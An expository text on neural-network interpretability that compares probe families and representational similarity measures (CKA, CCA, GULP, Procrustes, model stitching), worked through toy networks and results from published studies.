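In ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech than probes on the second, but those on the second were much more selective. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on whether one subtracts the probe's accuracy on the control task. That subtraction penalises layers that preserve the identity of each word, because they make the control task easier to memorise.

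Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, wrote the restriction into the definition of information. For a probe family V,

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

Here H_V(Z | h) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that probes in V can approach using the activations, and H_V(Z) is the lowest they can approach without them. If V contains every function, the difference H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h) is the ordinary mutual information between Z and h.

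The toy network A shows how much the choice of V matters. Suppose the property is whether its two units respond alike. This is true of inputs 1 and 4, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and false of inputs 2 and 3, at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which makes predicting it the XOR problem. Without the activations, the best prediction is a probability of 50% for every input, which gives a log loss of 1 bit.

A linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and converts this score into a probability. Whatever the weights, the scores of inputs 1 and 4 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of inputs 2 and 3. The probe can't raise one pair without raising the other equally, so the best it can do is to answer 50% everywhere. Its loss stays at 1 bit and the usable information is 0. (A straight line can still label three of the four inputs correctly by cutting off one corner, so accuracy would make the failure look milder.)

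A quadratic probe can also use the product x₁x₂. The score 5 × (1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂) is 5 for inputs 1 and 4 and −5 for the other two, so the probe gives the correct label a probability of 99.3% on every input, with a log loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the usable information as close to 1 bit as we like.

Suppose network C has A's two units and a third that holds their product. A linear probe on C can compute the same score.

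| Probe family | Usable information in A | Usable information in C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Quadratic | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All functions | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A and C differ as much as possible on this property when measured with linear probes, but not at all when measured with quadratic probes. The only difference between the networks is that C does the multiplication itself, while for A the probe has to do it.

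The wording of the property can change the result, just as the choice of probe family can. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes could tell black discs from white ones in its activations with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". The two labellings differ by an XOR, because a disc is black if it is "mine" with Black to move or "yours" with White to move. If a second network stored the colours directly, linear probes would rank it above OthelloGPT on the black/white labels and might rank it below on the mine/yours labels. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

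Training settings also restrict the family. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fitted linear probes to recover the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes from DINOv3-B/16, an image model pretrained without labels, and from a copy with random weights. With a fixed penalty on large probe weights, the probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions from the pretrained model and 33% from the random one. When cross-validation chose the penalty, the figures were 91% and 66%. The random network's features had far less variance, so its probes needed larger weights and the fixed penalty lowered their scores more. This is the same effect as the stretch in the toy pair, and it accounts for more than half of the gap between the two networks under the fixed penalty.

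### An argument for polynomial probes

If so much depends on the family of probes, we would like a reason for choosing one. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, look for that reason by considering networks that give the same output for every input. A property that a probe can read from one such network should therefore be readable from another with a probe from the same family.

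Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the last hidden layers of two networks, each with d units, and let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be the matrices that turn them into output scores. Identical scores mean that Λ₁h₁(x) = Λ₂h₂(x) for every input x. If Λ₂ has rank d, it has a left inverse, Λ₂⁺, and multiplying both sides by it gives

h₂(x) = Λ₂⁺Λ₁h₁(x)

A single matrix therefore maps the first layer to the second. It is invertible if Λ₁ also has rank d and the activations h₁(x) span all d dimensions. When the output scores include biases, the map may also include a shift, which makes it affine. Raghu and colleagues argued for CCA on the grounds that an invertible linear change to a layer can leave the outputs unchanged. The theorem adds that, under these conditions, this is the only kind of change to the last hidden layer that can do so.

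The rank condition requires at least as many outputs as units. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and a few thousand units can meet it, but a classifier with ten categories and 512 units can't.

Lee and Kondor then ask which probe families are stable under affine maps, meaning that if f is in the family, so is f applied after any invertible affine map. They also want the family to be small, meaning that its probes are exactly the weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions (a finite-dimensional linear space). They prove that the only families of continuous functions with both properties, apart from the family containing only the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. The polynomials up to degree 1 are the linear probes with a constant term.

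The one-dimensional case shows why. Shifting or stretching x² gives a combination of x², x and 1, so those three functions are enough to produce every shifted or stretched copy. Shifting the hinge function max(0, x) moves its bend, and combinations of a finite set of hinges can bend at only finitely many points. The exponential eˣ fails too, because stretching it produces e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, none of which is a combination of the others.

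The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "small". Neural probes with ten hidden units are also stable under affine maps, since their first layer can absorb the map, and they have a fixed number of weights. The theorem excludes them because they don't form a linear space, as the sum of two such probes may need twenty hidden units. The low-rank probes that Lee and Kondor use in their own experiments don't form a linear space either. The theorem is a good argument against families tied to particular units, but a weak one against small neural probes. It also doesn't cover the penalty on weights, which breaks the symmetry even when the family is linear.

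Lee and Kondor demonstrate the problem with probe families tied to individual units. They fitted two probes to a quadratic target in 64 dimensions, then changed the coordinates with 20 random affine maps. They could rewrite the full quadratic probe for the new coordinates by algebra alone, and its scores changed by at most about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to 50 products of particular coordinates did far worse after the change than predicting the mean.

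But a full quadratic probe on a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. To reduce this number, Lee and Kondor use a "rank-one" probe, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a linear term. Any affine change of coordinates turns one rank-one probe into another.

They tested these probes on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to decide whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on a product of the two words' numbers because both must be singular or both plural. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to each word, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained a linear, a quadratic and a rank-one probe on those scores. A harder version took the XOR of agreement and the verb's tense. The results below are AUROC values, the chance that a probe ranks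 a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Pythia model | Agreement: linear | Quadratic | Rank-one | Harder task: linear | Quadratic | Rank-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 0.635 | 0.684 | 0.798 |
| 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.612 | 0.689 | 0.800 |
| 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.803 |

The full quadratic probe contains every rank-one probe but does worse because it overfits. Its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995. A larger family of probes therefore does not necessarily score higher when data are limited.

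The choice of probe family also affects the comparison between models. On agreement, the largest model leads the smallest by 2 points with linear probes and by 5 with rank-one probes. On the harder task, the smallest model comes first with linear probes, the middle one with quadratic probes and the largest with rank-one probes. The leads with quadratic and rank-one probes are about the size of the spread between repeated runs, so I'd call the models tied on this task, though their measured order changes with the probe.

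Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences to stop the probe from recognising the sentence. Pythia therefore never processed the two words together, and the rank-one probe did all the comparing, so the result is not evidence that Pythia represents agreement as a product. The experiment does show that number can be read out at each word and that a probe that can multiply makes better use of it.

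### Comparing only what the probes can see

Lee and Kondor's theory also suggests comparing only what a set of probes can read from a layer. Suppose k linear probes are applied to a layer of d units, with their weights in a k × d matrix W. Moving the activations in a direction v with Wv = 0 changes no probe's score. Treating activations that differ only in such directions as the same gives the *probe-visible quotient*, which has at most k dimensions. With a single probe that reads the first unit, the toy networks A and B have identical quotients, although their second units differ by a factor of ten.

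Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes on two networks produce the same set of scoring functions on the inputs, and only the zero probe scores every input zero, then the two quotients correspond exactly and in only one natural way. Experiments are needed to test whether two real networks meet the first condition.

They trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, to detect toxicity, jailbreak attempts, harmful content and similar properties. To transfer the probes to Mistral-7B, a model from another company with a different architecture, they ran unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a linear map between the activations. They used labels for Mistral only to test the result. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a network with random weights.

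| Property | Qwen, original probe | Carried to Mistral | Carried to a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment probe works almost as well after it is transferred between the models, while the jailbreaking probe loses most of its usefulness. The claim that Qwen and Mistral share a representation is therefore too coarse, even for five related properties. Lee and Kondor describe the portability as partial and would not deploy the transferred probes without further validation.

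A linear map followed by a linear probe is another linear probe, so the carried probe is a linear probe on Mistral that has learned from Qwen's scores instead of from human labels. Its success shows that much of what Qwen's probe measures can be read linearly from Mistral's layer. The random network shows that this isn't automatic.

The choice of bank can reverse the conclusion for a given property. In another experiment, Lee and Kondor left a probe for privacy violations out of the bank. Only 1.4% of its direction lay in the part of the space that the remaining probes covered. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.677 when they carried it to Mistral through the quotient, and 0.929 when they used a linear map between whole layers. Qwen and Mistral therefore share this property according to the linear map, but mostly don't according to the quotient.

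Lee and Kondor consider the quotient's low figure a virtue, because nothing in the bank gave reason to expect the probe to work on Mistral. They call it a "silent failure" when a whole-layer map carries a probe successfully to every target model even though less than 5% of the probe's direction is visible to the bank. This happened for 24% of 21 properties. The name is harsh, since these probes did work, but it is reasonable to object that nobody could have known this without labels from the target model. I think the higher figure is the relevant one for deciding whether two networks share a property.

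### When the outputs are only nearly the same

The affine theorem requires identical outputs, which separately trained networks never have. The usual measure of closeness between output distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), averaged over inputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a nearly affine relation between two networks' representations.

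In their construction, each label has an output vector, and the activations for that label's inputs cluster around that vector's direction. A second network has the same clusters in a different arrangement, so labels that are neighbours in the first network lie apart in the second. No linear map takes one arrangement to the other. Lengthening all the output vectors makes both networks more confident in the same correct labels, so their outputs converge while the activations stay where they were. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the activations, which would be 1 for any invertible linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

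KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so differences between very unlikely labels barely affect it. Suppose one network gives an image 99.8% for cat, 0.19% for dog and 0.01% for ship, and another swaps the last two figures. The KL divergence is only about 0.005, even though the first network makes dog 19 times as likely as ship and the second does the reverse. If two networks' outputs are exactly equal, even these tiny probabilities must match, and much of the representation's geometry depends on them.

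Lee and Kondor have an approximate version of their theorem, with an error that depends on the output matrix. Nielsen and colleagues' construction doesn't contradict it if closeness is measured on the raw scores, because lengthening the output vectors also enlarges the differences between the scores. But requiring the raw scores to be close is much stronger than requiring similar behaviour on likely answers.

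Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between output distributions that is sensitive to differences on unlikely labels. It measures how much differences in log-probability vary. If this distance is at most ε and the layer has M dimensions, their measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. A dissimilarity of 1 is already high, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0001 for 4,096.

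The evidence from trained networks is more limited. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a final layer of only two units, so that they could plot the clusters. In one network the truck images lay between cars and ships, and in a retrained copy they lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, which isn't small, so the pair shows that clusters can be rearranged but doesn't illustrate the theorem. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters. On artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations.

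This weakens the case for treating affine maps as *the* differences to ignore. Probes that are not stable under affine maps can separate networks with identical behaviour, which is a defect if one cares about behaviour. But two real models that nearly always give the same answers may differ by more than an affine map, in which case linear probes can also tell them apart. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, whereas Lee and colleagues report that linear probes often work best in the middle of a network. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that other symmetries may hold in those middle layers.

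### Accurate probes on random networks

A successful linear probe doesn't establish that the network's activations are organised around the property. Kutluozen and colleagues show that if a random network has enough units, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, two hidden quantities generated the inputs, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide.

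They therefore also predict the activations from the property and measure the share of variance explained, which they call reverse predictivity. In the toy pair, a linear probe reads the first unit perfectly from both A and B. That unit carries half the variance in A and 1/101 of it in B, so reverse predictivity is 0.50 for A and 0.01 for B. In the simulation, at a width of 1,024 units, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for the network trained without a penalty on large weights, and 0.99 for the one trained with a strong penalty. Yet probes read the two quantities equally well from all three.

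On the drawn scenes, reverse predictivity for DINOv3-B/16 was 0.18 with pretrained weights and 0.02 with random ones. Pretraining organised the activations around the positions of the figures, though the positions left most of the variance in the activations unexplained. Which of two trained networks scores higher can also depend on the direction of prediction. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the share of variance in the positions that probes explained rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

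Reverse predictivity also depends on how the factors are described. Kutluozen and colleagues compared pretrained and random versions of DINOv3 and of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, on three collections of simple images with known factors such as shape, colour and angle. They encoded the factors in three ways. The "canonical" encoding represents an angle by its sine and cosine and leaves out categories such as shape. The "ordinal" encoding gives every factor a number from 0 to 1. The third is the canonical encoding plus a yes-or-no column for each category. The figures are reverse predictivity for the pretrained network minus that for the random one.

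| Images and network | Canonical | Ordinal | With category columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DINOv3 | −0.516 | −0.398 | −0.287 |
| dSprites, CLIP | +0.077 | +0.097 | +0.128 |
| 3D Shapes, DINOv3 | −0.559 | +0.075 | −0.094 |
| 3D Shapes, CLIP | −0.754 | −0.073 | −0.492 |
| MPI3D, DINOv3 | −0.213 | −0.344 | −0.478 |
| MPI3D, CLIP | +0.057 | −0.213 | −0.418 |

For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes and CLIP on MPI3D, the sign of the comparison depends on how one encodes the same facts about the same images. The random network also scores higher in several rows where the sign is stable. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that in pictures of one object on a plain background, factors such as position and colour account for much of the variation between pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels score 0.84. A random network whose representation stays close to its input can therefore score well, so high reverse predictivity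 doesn't establish learned structure either.

### Decodable and used

None of these comparisons measures how later layers use the probed activations. Suppose two networks have exactly the activations of toy network A, but the later layers of one use both units while those of the other use only the first. Every probe gives the two networks identical scores, although the second unit affects the output of only one of them.

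Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the network uses that information to do its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property, which explains some of the network's errors. A successful probe establishes the first. To test the second, one removes some of an activation's information about the property, changes nothing else about the activation, and checks whether the output gets worse. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish forming a representation from using it, and say a network uses a representation only if a specified intervention produces the corresponding change in behaviour.

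The test again requires choosing a probe family. To remove the information, we need to know in what form the later layers read it, and no one can tell this by looking at the weights. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention counts as removing the information only if it makes every successful probe in a set of plausible stand-ins less certain. The later layers limit which probes are plausible. If they are linear, so are the probes. This bases the choice of family on what the rest of the network can do with the activations, a reason that coordinate symmetry doesn't supply. Harding leaves open how to determine the full set of plausible probes for a real model.

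Leaving the activation "otherwise as it was" is also difficult, because one activation carries information about many properties. In toy network A, setting the first unit to ½ for every input removes what a linear probe could read about that unit. It also removes information about whether the two units respond alike, which a linear probe could never read. If the output gets worse, either loss could be the cause.

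## Similarity scores as averages over decoding tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA and CCA are a form of probing, although they are computed without choosing a property to test, as an ordinary probe requires. Linear CKA, for example, is the normalised average agreement between linear readouts of the two networks, taken over a particular distribution of properties.

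### From readouts to CKA

Let z be a target, a list of N numbers that gives the value of some property for each input. A linear readout of the first network is Xw, where w holds one weight per unit. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

(1/N) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards a readout that rises and falls with the target, and the second is a penalty. The paper mostly uses G = aC + bI, where C = XᵀX/N is the covariance matrix of the units and I is the identity matrix. Increasing a penalizes large readout values more, and increasing b penalizes large weights more. In a brain, these penalties would correspond to the energy a neuron uses to fire and the resources needed to maintain strong synapses. With a = 1 and b = λ, the procedure is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights.

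Setting the derivative to zero gives w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/N, so the readout is

Xw = K_X z, where K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/N

The second network's readout is K_Y z. The inner product of the two readouts is zᵀK_XK_Y z, which is the sum, over all pairs of inputs (i, j), of zᵢzⱼ times entry (i, j) of K_XK_Y.

Now average over many targets. Suppose that the values of z for two different inputs are uncorrelated, and that the value for each input has a mean square of 1. The terms with i ≠ j then average to zero and only the diagonal of K_XK_Y remains:

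average of ⟨K_X z, K_Y z⟩ = Tr(K_XK_Y)

If we penalize only large weights (a = 0), K_X is XXᵀ up to a constant, and the trace is proportional to the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the square roots of each network's average agreement with itself gives linear CKA. If we penalize only large readout values (b = 0), the same steps give the mean squared canonical correlation for layers of equal width. The dispute over whether to ignore all invertible linear maps is therefore also a dispute over whether to penalize large weights.

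### The toy pair, task by task

The toy networks A and B have four inputs, so every target is a weighted sum of four basic ones. Under CKA's penalty, with b = ¼ to remove the constants, the readouts are:

| Target | Readout from A | Readout from B | Normalised agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same value for every input | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Unit 1's property (inputs 3 and 4 against 1 and 2) | 1 × target | 1 × target | 1 |
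| Unit 2's property (inputs 2 and 4 against 1 and 3) | 1 × target | 100 × target | 1 |
| Whether the two units respond alike | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For targets of length 1, the inner products are 1 for unit 1's property and 100 for unit 2's, so their sum is 101. A's agreement with itself is 1² + 1² = 2, and B's is 1² + 100² = 10,001. The normalised average is 101/(√2 × √10,001) = 0.71, as before.

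The networks agree perfectly on each unit's property, but the average is 0.71 because CKA normalises after averaging. It compares the strengths of the readouts, which are (1, 1) in A and (1, 100) in B, and B's long axis accounts for almost all of B's agreement with itself.

The difference is real for properties that mix the two units. The engineer's monitor adds both activations, which corresponds to the target (−1, 0, 0, 1). A's readout reproduces this target, but B's is (−50.5, 49.5, −49.5, 50.5), where the value for input 2 is almost as high as the value for input 4. The monitor raised a false alarm on B because of the same confusion. An ordinary regression with free weights would recover the target exactly from either network. CKA's readouts aren't regressions in the usual sense, since they can overshoot the target a hundredfold.

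### The hidden vocabulary

The result assumes that targets are uncorrelated across inputs and equally variable. Giving every input an independent random label satisfies this assumption. So does choosing an input at random and making the task to detect that input, with the targets suitably scaled. The formula depends on the targets only through the averages of zᵢzⱼ, so both sets of tasks give the same CKA.

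Neither set resembles the properties that people usually ask about. Random labels are as likely to differ between two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart as between a photograph of a dog and one of a teapot. CKA therefore has a vocabulary of properties, although nobody chose it. The vocabulary consists of every possible labelling of the inputs, with no preference for labellings that treat similar inputs alike.

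For any other distribution of tasks, the average agreement is Tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where entry (i, j) of K_z is the average of zᵢzⱼ. Harvey and colleagues sketch a version in which similar inputs tend to have similar target values, with a length scale that sets how quickly the target values diverge as inputs become less similar. The researcher then has to specify which inputs are similar, perhaps by comparing pixels. K_z is a table of similarities between inputs, so choosing the tasks amounts to introducing a third representation.

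The choice can matter enormously. Suppose the tasks consist only of the toy networks' two unit properties, and we vary how much weight the second one gets:

| Weight on unit 2's property | Normalised average agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Agreement on each property is 1 throughout. At a weight of 1%, unit 1's property accounts for 99% of A's agreement with itself and unit 2's for 99% of B's, so the two profiles hardly overlap. Anyone interested in a few named properties would do better to report the agreement on each.

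Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, suggest another way to avoid choosing weights. They prove that if two representations hold the same information about a detailed property, such as a dog's breed, they also hold the same information about any coarser property it determines, such as whether the breed is large. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, so agreement on it implies agreement on every other task.

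With restricted probes, success on a finer decoding task implies success on a coarser one only under a further condition. A linear classifier can tell the four inputs apart both in A and in network C, which adds the product of A's two units. But a linear probe can answer the coarser question of whether the two units respond alike only in C. The implication holds again if the probes for the coarser question may first identify the input and then merge the answers. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require the probe families for the two tasks to be coherent.

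### Best and worst cases

An average over decoding tasks can be high even when only one of the two networks makes a particular property available. For example, A and C have a linear CKA of 0.94, although only one of them makes it possible to read out whether the two units respond alike.

Harvey and colleagues therefore also give formulas for the targets of length 1 on which the readouts agree most and least. The inner products for these targets are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X). For A and B under CKA's penalty, the largest is 100, when the target is unit 2's property, and the smallest is 0.

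The minimum agreement between the two readouts over all targets can never be above zero, even for two identical networks, because centring the columns makes both readouts zero when the target is constant. Among targets that can be decoded from both A and B, the minimum is 1, for unit 1's property. A negative minimum is more informative, because it means that the two readouts point in opposing directions for some target. This can happen even when the networks are positively related. For example, if each network has a single unit and the two units correlate at 0.5, a target that correlates positively with one unit and negatively with the other produces opposed readouts.

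### GULP: a limit on disagreement

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues had already defined a worst-case distance in *GULP* (2022). They rescale each representation so that its activation vectors have a mean squared length of 1, fit a ridge regression from each representation to the same target, and measure the root-mean-square difference between the predictions. GULP is the largest such difference over all targets with a mean square of at most 1.

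Ridge regression shrinks a target that lies along a direction of variance c by the factor c/(c + λ). After rescaling, both of A's units have a variance of ½, while B's have 1/101 and 100/101. The disagreements are:

| λ | Unit 1's property | Unit 2's property | GULP, by its closed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

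At λ = 0, GULP carries the same information as CCA, so A and B are identical by this measure. With any positive λ, GULP is zero only if a rotation or reflection relates the rescaled representations. Most of the disagreement between A and B then comes from unit 1's property, because B's first unit is so weak after rescaling that the penalty suppresses it.

The values in the last column are slightly larger than the greatest disagreement on any single task. The closed formula, ‖K_X − K_Y‖, combines the squared disagreements over a complete set of unrelated tasks. The proof that it equals the worst case moves the maximum inside an average, so it establishes only an upper bound. That bound still guarantees that if the formula gives 0.05, ridge predictions from the two networks differ by at most 0.05 on any task of the stated size. The predictions may agree because both networks fail at the task,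 as A and B do on whether their units respond alike.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted ridge regressions to predict the labels from each network's representation, and compared the predictions on other images. For each λ they tried, GULP with the same λ ranked pairs of networks by disagreement better than CKA, CCA or PWCCA. This test tends to favor GULP, since random labels are exactly the tasks its formula averages over.

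Predicting age from photographs of faces was a fairer test. GULP did far better than the older measures when the regression used λ = 1 or 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² its best version only matched CKA and Procrustes. GULP failed to predict how the networks would differ on logistic regression, which predicts a category. A guarantee for ridge regression evidently doesn't extend to the classifiers that most probing studies use.

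No single λ suited every purpose either. In tests on BERT language models, large values of λ best tracked differences in probing accuracy, while small values better tracked accuracy on unfamiliar sentences.

### The Procrustes bound

Procrustes distance doesn't equal an average over tasks, but Harvey and colleagues prove that it limits one. Scale K_X and K_Y so that each has a trace of 1. Let D² be the average squared difference between the readouts, and let P be the Procrustes distance between the correspondingly scaled representations. Then

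P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, a count of the dimensions along which the two tables differ, with large differences counting for more. R is at least 2 unless the tables are identical, so D² can't exceed 2P². A small Procrustes distance therefore implies a small average disagreement.

The reverse guarantee weakens as R grows. For example, two layers might share one direction that carries half of each layer's variance, while each layer's other half is spread evenly over 1,000 directions that have no counterpart in the other layer. P² is then 1, halfway to its maximum of 2, while D² is only 0.0005. Linear CKA is 0.999 and the Procrustes cosine is 0.50. The networks' readouts differ completely for any property that depends only on the unshared directions, but each of those directions is so weak that its readout hardly affects CKA's average. The Procrustes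 score is the better warning here, unless there is reason to think that later layers do not use weak directions.

For A and B, R is 2, the smallest possible value, and P² is 0.45. The bound still leaves a wide range for D², from 0.10 to 0.80. The actual value is 0.48.

### Linear readouts on fixed inputs

All these results concern linear readouts. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025), in *Uniform Kernel Prober*, extend GULP to kernel ridge regression, whose readouts can be nonlinear functions of the activations. The kernel determines which changes to the activations the distance ignores. With a Gaussian kernel, these include rotations and shifts. The extension enlarges the set of properties that can be read out, but it still requires choosing a kernel and a penalty.

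The scores also compare the networks only on the inputs shown, since a target is a list of values for those inputs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that GULP computed from a sample approaches its value for the whole distribution, but their error bound grows as 1/λ³. Keeping that bound constant while making λ ten times smaller requires a million times as many inputs. In practice, 10,000 images were enough for their ImageNet comparisons. The classifiers still grouped by architecture when the inputs were handwritten digits or faces, so rough groupings can persist when the inputs change.

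Networks whose readouts agree can also differ in how their individual units respond. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and another 20 with an added loss that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. By mean CKA, the ordinary networks were as similar to the specialised networks as to one another (0.976 in both cases), and the RSA and Procrustes scores didn't differ significantly either. Yet the specialised networks had more sharply tuned units and more separate pathways for each digit.

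CKA and Procrustes can miss such a change because they are unaffected by rotations, which mix specialised units together. The two groups did behave slightly differently on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary networks were 32% accurate and the specialised ones 28%.

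## Learned maps between networks, and how flexible they may be

The engineer who divided B's second unit by ten, so that A's alarm would work on B, was mapping B's activations to A's. Nobody knows such a map in advance for two large networks, so researchers learn one from examples. Whether a good map shows that the networks share a representation depends on which maps the researchers allowed and what they counted as success.

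### Regression

The simplest learned map is a linear regression. Given centred activation matrices X and Y, least squares finds the matrix W that makes ‖XW − Y‖ as small as possible. The score is the share of Y's variance that the map explains:

R² = 1 − ‖XW − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

The toy networks A and B predict each other perfectly, but R² is not symmetric in general. For example, A and B both perfectly predict a third network whose only unit is a copy of B's second unit, but that network explains half of A's variance and 100/101 of B's. An invertible linear change to the predictors X does not change R², but the same change to the target Y can.

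W has an entry for every pair of units, so it can also fit chance correlations. Even if Y is pure noise, a layer with p linearly independent units explains on average p/(N − 1) of Y's variance over N inputs, or 51% with 512 units and 1,000 inputs. Researchers therefore score the map on inputs they did not use to fit it.

### Stitching

A regression can explain most of a layer's variance and still miss what the next layer needs. Stitching tests the map by running the rest of the network on its output:

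1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of one, the sender, and the later layers of the other, the receiver.
2. Join them with a stitching layer, usually an affine map. In a convolutional network it applies the same map at every position in the image, and in a transformer to every token.
3. Freeze both halves and fit only the stitching layer.
4. Compare the joined network's accuracy with the receiver's own.

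If the accuracies are close, researchers usually conclude that the receiver's later layers can perform the task using the sender's representation, and that the two representations are therefore similar in function.

There are two ways to fit the stitching layer. Task-loss matching runs each input through the whole joined network and adjusts the stitching layer to reduce errors in the final output. Direct matching uses regression to map the sender's activations as closely as possible onto the receiver's activations for the same inputs, without involving the later layers.

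Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. According to Csiszárik and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrid networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals. When the networks were joined at an early layer, this could happen even if the one supplying the first layers had been trained on a different task. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak successfully stitched networks as different as a transformer and a convolutional residual network. They proposed an "Anna Karenina" hypothesis, that all successful models end up with roughly the same internal representations.

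Csiszárik and colleagues worked on the problem independently in the same year, using pairs of image networks that differed only in their starting weights. With task-loss matching, the worst join kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy, and most kept far more. Direct matching worked at many layers but failed badly at several.

They then compared stitching with similarity scores. Starting from the least-squares map, they trained the stitching layer on the task and measured the similarity between its output and the receiver's own activations. The joined network improved while both R² and CKA fell. R² had to fall because least squares had already maximised it, but CKA did not have to. They also stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. Ordinary stitches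 between separately trained networks of the same type averaged 0.92, so by this measure the network was less similar to itself than separately trained networks were to each other.

When the stitching layer was limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, maps trained on the task did better than maps chosen to preserve the most variance. The later layers evidently rely on some directions more than their variance would suggest, which counts against any measure that weights directions by variance.

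### Inputs that merely happen to work

The toy alarm, which goes off when network A's two activations add up to more than 1.5, shows how task-loss matching can mislead. A sender network with one unit, u, that is 1 for input 4 and 0 for the others cannot distinguish inputs 1, 2 and 3. A stitching layer that turns u into (2u, 0) still makes the alarm work perfectly, because the sum is 2 for input 4 and 0 for the rest. The alarm responds correctly to the activations (2, 0) even though network A never produces them.

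Direct matching would send inputs 1, 2 and 3 to (⅓, ⅓) and input 4 to (1, 1). The alarm would still work, so the mismatch again wouldn't show up in accuracy, but it would show up in R², because the map explains only a third of A's variance.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that in real networks, oddly, late layers of one could be stitched into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, examined this problem with the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used. They trained ten convolutional ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and added an easier test within a single network, where each layer's best match should be itself. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

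| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Copy, ResNet | Copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

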